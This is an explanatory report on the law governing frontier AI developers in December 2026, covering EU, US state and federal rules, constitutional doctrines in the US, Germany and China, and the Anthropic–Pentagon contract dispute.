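# Constitutional Limits and International Governance of Frontier AI Development

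## Who builds frontier AI and what rules apply to them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A general-purpose model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can write, translate, program and operate other software without a separate design for each task. Which models qualify as frontier changes over time, as a model that led the field in 2023 is ordinary by 2026. Governments take an interest partly because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military or otherwise dangerous uses. For example, the same model could help either a hospital or a criminal find weak points in the hospital's software.

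A developer is whoever trains the model. It could be a government or several states together, but in 2026 it is nearly always a private company, usually American or Chinese. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Mistral, in France, is the best-known developer outside those two countries.

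Cost explains much of this concentration. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. The total arithmetic this takes, called training compute, is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). California and Illinois both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. Renting the chips at two dollars an hour each would cost about $140 million, excluding salaries, failed experiments and the cost of running the finished model for customers. Newer chips do the same arithmetic for less money, but developers have tended to spend the savings on larger models.

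This concentration helps regulators, because they have perhaps a dozen companies to deal with, and those companies need data centres that are hard to hide. It also leaves a handful of executives and boards to decide what the models can do, who may use them and when they are safe enough to release. Most people live in countries with no frontier developer and have no vote in the countries that have one. The high cost of training no longer offers protection once a model is trained, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run it for a small fraction of that cost. Several Chinese developers and some American ones publish their weights for anyone to download.

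### Constitutions, public law and treaties

A national constitution is the supreme law of a state. It sets up the state's organs, such as its legislature and courts, and limits their power, often through a list of rights. It is part of public law, which governs public authorities and their dealings with people. Public law also includes administrative law, under which a court may review, for instance, whether a ministry followed a fair procedure before refusing someone a licence. Companies are mostly subject to private law, such as contract law, and to the statutes that regulate them. Regulation does not turn a company into a public authority, so a chemical company must follow safety rules but does not owe its neighbours free speech or due process. In the United States, most constitutional rights bind only government under the state action doctrine.

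A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only states that consent to it. Treaties usually apply to companies indirectly. A state promises to control what happens on its territory, then passes a national law that does so. An international organisation is a body that states create, normally by treaty, with its own legal existence, so it can employ staff, own property and sign agreements in its own name. An example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material.

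In AI, "constitution" can also mean a document in which a company states how its model should behave. Anthropic publishes one under that name for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a counterpart called the Model Spec. The company writes its model constitution, trains the model on it or towards it, and can amend it without a vote or a judge's approval. The document is not law, although a company that misdescribes its practices may face liability under other rules. The news article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the word more loosely, for a White House accord that is neither a national constitution nor a model constitution.

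### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union (EU) has the most demanding rules for frontier developers. The EU is based on treaties, but its regulations apply directly in its member states. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

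The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The duties apply mainly when a provider places a model on the EU market, so a foreign developer that stays out of that market largely escapes them.

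China also regulates AI through access to its market. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public-facing services that can influence public opinion. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but state laws cover part of the field. The first was California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Law Update*. It requires developers above the 10²⁶ threshold to publish risk frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face stricter requirements, and penalties reach $1 million per violation.

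New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that are not yet in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the State Senate's official contents page for the act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, so the office can add detail as the field changes quickly without going back to the legislature. When she signed the first version in December 2025, Hochul announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

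Illinois goes furthest of the three states. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it requires yearly independent audits, which California and New York do not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

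A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must write a framework for managing such risks, publish it and comply with it. The developer, not the legislature, chooses the safety thresholds and protective measures, and the attorney general can seek a penalty against a developer that breaks its own framework. The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company, checks compliance with these obligations but need not certify that the model is safe. John Bailey defends the general approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. However, this flexibility also allows a developer with modest commitments to comply fully.

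Some of the Illinois duties apply to a company's internal activity before a public release. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in revenue, must send the state's emergency management agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, and within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also file a yearly statement of their identity, offices, owners and contacts. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without it, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The act does not let officials halt a training run or forbid a release because a model is dangerous,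 and private citizens cannot sue under it.

Illinois's frontier AI safety act generally takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act defines a "person" who can be a frontier developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A federal agency that trained its own frontier model would therefore fall outside the law.

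These state laws may not last in their present form. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and President Donald Trump's administration wants a single, light national standard. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order is not a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main attempts to override state AI laws had come from the executive branch, none of them by statute. A pending bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing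 and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping more protective state laws.

The federal government addresses frontier AI through Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security. The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses that test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such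 a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.

The order requires officials to do these things but requires nothing of developers. Section 3(c) rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Outsiders have also had trouble seeing how the scheme works. On 9 September 2026, policy advocates were still asking the White House to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

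On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of its wording. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, empower an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord leaves open whether it would make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

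The companies have begun to set dates for these promises. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to have" their board committees meet by the same date. The accord sets no penalty for missing a date.

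| Rule | Date of effect | What it can compel from a developer | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Withdrawal from the market; fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation |
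| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Transparency, incident reports, disclosure filing | $1 million, then $3 million, as announced in 2025 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As California, plus disclosure filing and yearly audit | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Nothing; early government access is voluntary | None |
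| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Nothing; the company promises controls and audits | None |

For a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million in the EU but only $1 million, or 0.005 percent of turnover, for a first violation in Illinois. Even the EU's rules treat the developer as a business that sells a risky product. They do not address whether a company whose models many people depend on for work, information or public services should owe those people duties like a government's, such as giving reasons for a decision or providing a hearing before an independent judge. So the first question is whether developers should be bound only by ordinary regulation of this kind or also by the limits that national constitutions place on public power. The answer may change if the developer is itself a government.

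National law may not be enough, whatever it contains. Illinois can fine a company that operates in Illinois, and the European Commission can order a model off the European market, but neither can inspect a data centre in China or recall weights that people around the world have already copied. Governments that want such powers would need a treaty, an international body above national law, or both.

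## Whom a national constitution binds

The state action doctrine follows from the wording of the US Constitution. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, begins "Congress shall make no law", and the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states and their cities to respect most constitutional rights, begins its prohibitions with "No State shall". A private company can therefore refuse a customer's political message without violating the customer's constitutional right to free speech, unless the refusal is state action, meaning conduct that a court can attribute to a federal, state or municipal government.

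### How US courts identify state action

A court first asks whether the body is part of the government. If it is, the Constitution applies to everything it does. If the body is private, the court examines the challenged act and attributes it to the government only if the body was exercising a traditional public function, the government compelled the act, or the government took part in it.

The test for government companies comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, signed a contract in 1992 to show an advertisement in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, rejected it because it was political. Congress had set up Amtrak as a corporation and declared in the statute that it would not be a government agency. Eight of the nine justices held that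 Amtrak was nevertheless part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because three conditions were met:

- The government had created it by special law.
- It existed to pursue governmental objectives.
- The government kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a state could otherwise escape its constitutional duties by forming a company. Louisiana, for instance, could bring back racially segregated trains by running them through a state-owned railway. In a 2015 case about Amtrak, the Court again gave actual federal control more weight than Congress's label (The United States Law Week, 2015).

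The large American developers do not meet these conditions. Private founders set them up under ordinary company law, and the government does not appoint their boards. A federal shareholding alone would not change this. Scalia distinguished Amtrak from a private company whose stock the federal government holds temporarily, and from a bank in which Georgia had held a minority stake. Permanent federal control of a developer's board would make the company much more like Amtrak, especially if Congress passed a special law to reorganise it for public purposes.

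The public function test is unlikely to bring a company that stays private under the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a non-profit organisation that New York City had chosen to run public access channels on cable television. Two producers sued after the organisation suspended them, allegedly because of their views. The Court ruled against them five to four, holding that the First Amendment binds a private body under this test only if it exercises a power "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a Harvard Law Review comment, notes that the precedents cover little beyond running elections and company towns.

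Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that providing a place for speech is not something only governments do, since grocery stores put up community bulletin boards and comedy clubs hold open-mic nights. Justia's summary of the ruling, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), adds that neither extensive regulation nor a government licence, contract or grant of monopoly turns a company into a state actor. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the organisation had taken over the city's job, and with it the city's duties.

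Answering questions and drafting text have never been exclusive government functions, so a chatbot company would fail this test however many people depended on it. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company with a state-approved monopoly cut off a customer, and the Supreme Court held that she had no constitutional right to a hearing first. If the Constitution did not bind a regulated monopoly, it is hard to see how it would bind a chatbot company with several competitors. A developer that ran an election for a state would be in a different position, because running elections has traditionally been an exclusive government function.

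The government does not compel a company's action merely by permitting it. In *Jackson*, state law allowed the company to cut off service, but the company made the choice. Similarly, a law that requires a developer to publish a safety framework does not turn every refusal by its model into state action. But if a statute required models to refuse a particular kind of request, a user could challenge the statute itself.

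The rule on joint action comes from *Burton v. Wilmington Parking Authority* (1961), in which a restaurant that leased space in a publicly owned parking building refused to serve a Black customer. The Court treated the public landlord as a participant in the discrimination. It later confined that decision to tenants of public property. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in *Lebron*, warned that government is involved in so much of society that a broad test would subject the most ordinary activities to constitutional challenge. Selling a model to a federal department would therefore not be enough to make a developer a state actor. A claim of joint action would be much stronger if officials and company staff decided together which users to cut off.

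### Threats from officials

An official can also restrict speech by threatening a company that carries it. The Supreme Court addressed this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she told the insurance market Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing its legal infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. In an opinion quoted by the ABA Journal, Justice Sotomayor wrote for a unanimous Court that Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but could not threaten enforcement to punish the group's advocacy.

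According to the legal archive Oyez, a court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in all the circumstances, as a threat of adverse government action. The principle dates from a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission pressed distributors to drop books it found objectionable. Sotomayor reads the principle to mean that an official may not do indirectly what she may not do directly, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*.

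The NRA won on this principle but later lost the case. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true, so the group still had to prove them. Before it could, the federal appeals court in New York dismissed the suit in 2025, as the references in the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* show. The appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

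### One refusal and three possible claims

Suppose a citizen asks an AI model to draft a leaflet urging people to vote against her state's governor, and the model refuses. Whether she has a constitutional claim depends on who caused the refusal.

If an AI company chooses not to help a user with campaign material, she has no constitutional claim against it. She could sue for breach of contract if the terms of service promised such help, or under consumer protection law if the company falsely advertised itself as politically neutral. Federal anti-discrimination law is unlikely to help her because it does not list political opinion as a protected characteristic.

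The refusal may follow a rule in the company's model constitution, but that document is not law. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, notes that no outsider oversees how developers enforce these documents and leaves open what would give any process the right to bind a private developer.

If the governor's aide threatened the company with an investigation unless its model stopped producing such leaflets, she could sue the aide under the First Amendment. Section 1983, a federal statute, lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while using state or local authority. *Lights, Camera, State Action*, a case note in the Cardozo Law Review, explains that this statute rarely applies to private defendants. She could seek damages and an order against further threats, although qualified immunity might defeat the damages claim. She could still seek an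 order against a federal official, but in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officials for retaliation against speech.

Her main difficulty would be proof. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims because they could not trace particular removals to particular officials, and the platforms had moderation policies of their own. An AI user is in a worse position, since a refusal looks the same to her whether or not anyone threatened the company. The company knows about the threat and could sue the aide, but it has to keep dealing with his office.

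If a state agency runs the model, the First Amendment applies directly and she could sue the responsible officials under section 1983. She might still lose, because the government may choose its own message and may sometimes keep a service free of politics if it treats all viewpoints alike. Lebron lost for the second reason when his case returned to the appeals court, which accepted Amtrak's practice of keeping political advertising off that billboard. Her claim would be much stronger if the agency's model wrote leaflets for the governor but refused to write them against him.

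The case is harder if the agency buys access to a commercial model and the refusal comes from the developer's training. The court would have to decide whether the agency adopted the developer's rule as its own, which existing cases do not settle.

### Germany and China

German courts give constitutional rights some effect between private parties. The leading case is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Lüth* judgment of 1958. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic Nazi film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor obtained an order against Lüth under a Civil Code provision on intentionally harming others in a way that offends good morals.

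The Constitutional Court overturned the order. It held that basic rights mainly protect people against the state but also express values that influence the whole legal system. Civil courts must therefore interpret broad terms such as "good morals" in light of those rights. A civil court is a public authority, so a judge who ignores the right to free expression violates the constitution. The losing party can then file a constitutional complaint with the Constitutional Court. Lawyers call this indirect effect, because the right operates through the interpretation of private law.

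In Germany, the user with the leaflet would therefore sue the developer in a civil court under her contract. The court would weigh her freedom of expression against the developer's rights, including its freedom to run its business. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice used this balancing to strike down some of Facebook's terms. Facebook could set stricter rules for posts than the criminal law does, but it had to tell users when it removed a post, give reasons and let them respond. This resembles the procedural duty American courts refused to impose in *Jackson*. Such a duty may help an AI user less, because she can take her request to another model, whereas someone whose post Facebook removes loses an audience there.

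State ownership also matters more in Germany. In its 2011 *Fraport* judgment, the Constitutional Court held that basic rights directly bind a company in which public authorities hold most of the shares. The company, which operated Frankfurt airport, had barred a woman from protesting in the terminal. Unlike the *Lebron* test, this rule applies even if no special law created the company.

As written, China's constitution applies more widely than either of these. Article 5 requires all enterprises, state organs and political parties to abide by it, and Article 35 gives citizens freedom of speech. But Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating the constitution or decide cases based on its rights alone. The power to interpret it belongs to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature.

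China's Supreme People's Court tried a different approach in 2001, when it approved compensation for Qi Yuling after someone violated her constitutional right to education by using her name to take a college place. The court withdrew that ruling in 2008, and its 2016 rules on drafting civil judgments bar judges from citing the constitution as the basis of a decision, though they may discuss its principles in their reasoning.

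A Chinese user can therefore sue a developer under ordinary statutes, such as the Civil Code or the law on personal information, and can challenge some official decisions under administrative law. She can also ask the Standing Committee to review a regulation she believes conflicts with the constitution, but she cannot compel the committee to act. She has no usable free speech claim over the leaflet. The rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a developer may have to refuse her request.

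### Constitutional protection for developers

A constitution can also protect developers from the state. American companies have free speech rights, and Anthropic has relied on the First Amendment in litigation against the federal government. These rights limit what a legislature can do about the gap that *Halleck* leaves. Howe, a Supreme Court reporter, notes that Kavanaugh thought New York could still pass a law restricting the channel operator's editorial discretion, provided the law was constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), however, most of the justices said that a social media company engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts. A statute that forced chatbots to help with every political message could face a similar objection.

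Licensing raises the issue more directly, because the government would decide whether a model may exist or reach the public. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any such scheme, but Congress could create one. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how courts might respond to two policies. One would require a licence to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. The other would classify sensitive AI research as secret. Mark was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development.

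The first issue is whether an AI model is speech. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably covers training algorithms, because people write them in readable code and discuss them with one another. They think it probably does not cover weights, which are instructions to a machine that nobody reads number by number. They expect courts to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using the model, not of the model itself. On that view, the leaflet in the earlier example would be the citizen's own speech.

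Their argument about weights relies partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish encryption software. They read the appeals court as denying First Amendment protection to object code, the form of a program that machines execute. But the court left that question open, and later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never produced a ruling. Another federal appeals court said in 2001 that even object code can be speech. Weights may fall outside the First Amendment, but *Bernstein* gives regulators little basis for assuming so.

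#### Licences and secrecy

If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a prior restraint, meaning that the government restricts speech before it happens. Courts allow a licensing scheme to restrain speech in advance if it contains four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

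According to Mark and Scher, a scheme would not need these safeguards if it regulated only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of content. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the scheme to be substantially related to an important government interest. If the scheme targeted particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, courts would apply strict scrutiny, and the government would have to show that the scheme was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest.

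Mark and Scher think a safety licence could pass either test. They distinguish testing a model for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or helping to build a weapon, from censoring the opinions it expresses. As an example of censorship, they cite DeepSeek's R1 model, which avoids criticising the Chinese Communist Party. They concede that the line is hard to draw, since a language model acts mostly by producing text and safety training can shift the political opinions it expresses.

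*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) has been cited to show that courts accept speculative harms. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. But the ban covered help given in coordination with those groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. Releasing weights for anyone to download looks more like independent publication, so a court could distinguish *Holder*.

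Classifying AI research as secret would be harder to defend. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". That wording comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

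The government did obtain such an order in 1979, when a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Officials could also point to the bomb's known destructive power. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and they doubted that a court would accept a forecast instead.

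#### The agency's authority and procedure

Even a licence that satisfied the First Amendment would need a basis in statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models, so licensing would require a new statute. They also doubt that a president could use the Defense Production Act, which exists to secure supplies for national defence, to restrict a model's release.

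The agency would also have to move quickly. Mark and Scher estimate that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days (or 180 for a complex rule), and review of the final rule another 90. That makes 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. They also estimate that getting permission to collect standard information from ten or more people or companies takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 once the final 60-day review is included.

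They recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from these procedures. The exemption would save time, but it would remove the stage at which developers and the public can object to a vague or politically slanted standard. Courts would have more reason to look closely at the four safeguards.

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, also imposes requirements. Mark and Scher do not think a company has a fundamental right to develop technology, so an ordinary safety rule needs only a rational basis. A company that already holds a licence has a stronger claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. A licensed AI developer could similarly demand notice and an impartial hearing. In an emergency, officials could probably act before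 a hearing, as courts have allowed them to do with diseased food.

Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence and to make licences expire unless renewed. They also suggest keeping evidence of non-compliance, in case a developer claims that regulators singled it out for no rational reason.

Mark and Scher leave out the Takings Clause, under which a developer might demand compensation if the government blocked a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. On MIRI's page for the project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) calls the analysis a starting point and says the subject lies outside the supervising team's expertise. Mark and Scher's case for licensing is more convincing than their case for classification because it rests on a long line of decisions about permits. The licensing case depends on Congress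 writing standards about what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses.

The table compares how constitutional rights apply to four kinds of developer in the United States and Germany. It leaves out China, where courts do not enforce constitutional rights directly against any of the four.

| Developer | Rights that bind it in the United States | Who can enforce them in the United States | Position in Germany |
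|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Generally none | No one against the company; a user can sue an official who coerced it | Indirect effect; the user sues in a civil court |
| Government contractor | Rights affected by conduct that government compels or shares in, or by a traditional public function | The person affected, but only for that conduct | Direct effect when it exercises official powers; otherwise indirect |
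| State-owned company | All rights that bind government, if it meets the *Lebron* conditions | The person affected, as against a government body | Direct effect if public authorities control it |
| Government department | Free speech, due process, equal protection and the other limits on government | The person affected: section 1983 against state or local officials; usually only a court order against federal ones | Direct effect; a constitutional complaint is available after the ordinary courts |

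## The argument that powerful AI should answer to public law

A private AI company can turn away a user or rewrite its model's rules without giving the reasons or the hearing that a constitution often requires of government. Some people think this should change as AI models become more powerful. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers make decisions that affect everyone's safety and liberty.
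2. Anyone with that kind of power should need authorisation, publish reasons, face independent review and be removable.
3. Corporate governance gives the public none of these.
4. Public law should therefore supply them.

Developers' decisions affect public safety. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos, a new model, for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), but Anthropic made the decision to deploy it.

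The effect on liberty is harder to show. A refusal matters little to a user while a competing model will do the job. It would matter much more if one developer were far ahead of the rest, or if most employers and public offices relied on the same model. Andrew Hall, a political economist who has helped Meta design outside oversight of its content decisions, considers the extreme case in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He argues that a company with a decisive lead in AI might outthink its regulators and shape public opinion, so society would have to impose limits before the company gained that lead. This is a forecast, and Hall thinks catastrophe is probably less likely than most of the people who wrote Anthropic's model constitution believe.

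People demand that governments be authorised, give reasons, accept review and be removable, because a government can use force and its subjects cannot easily leave. A company's customers agreed to its terms and can usually leave. But someone who loses her savings in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model, in which case the company cannot claim that she consented. The law already deals with risks of this kind. A drug company needs official approval before it sells a new medicine, and it can lose that approval if the medicine proves dangerous. The premise about power therefore holds for decisions that endanger bystanders, provided that removal can mean taking a product off the market as well as replacing the people in charge.

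The claim about corporate governance is mostly right. Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the public has no vote. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that is eventually supposed to choose a majority of its board, but Hall counts this as an internal check. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task of governing AI companies". The safety frameworks and audits that some states require came from legislatures, not company boards.

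### Three remedies

Suppose a developer plans to release a model that can find unknown flaws in banking software. Public law could respond by regulating the company, imposing constitution-like duties on it, or moving development into the state.

Under regulation, a statute would require tests and an agency might delay or refuse the model's release, but the developer would otherwise run its business as it liked. Under constitution-like duties, the developer would owe people some of what a government owes them. For example, a bank refused early access could demand reasons, and a user whose account the developer closed could appeal to someone independent. If the state developed the model, officials would decide whether to release it, and the constitution would bind them directly.

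The argument most strongly supports regulation, because its best evidence is the risk to bystanders, and safety law is the usual way to control such risks. It also supports constitution-like duties, but only for decisions that single out a person who has no good alternative. Notice, reasons and an appeal would suit these cases, and German judges required much the same of Facebook. A duty to treat all lawful requests alike would be harder to justify, because it would conflict with the developer's speech rights and could force the developer to help with requests that are legal but dangerous to others.

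The argument's premises show that private power over AI needs outside checks, which a government can impose without owning the company. They do not show that the state should develop AI itself. State development would replace executives with officials bound by the constitution, but it would also give control of the models to the body that runs the police and the army.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

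A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tests the argument. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic allowed the department some uses that it denied ordinary customers, but its terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each target.

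In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

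Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The district court later noted that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

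Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Because he relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts.

The federal district court in California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation in April. It contrasted military needs during an active conflict with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one (The National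 Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

| Issue | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Hostile motive | Required, and absent | Not required |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against Anthropic's public criticism | The contract dispute, not the criticism, caused the exclusion |
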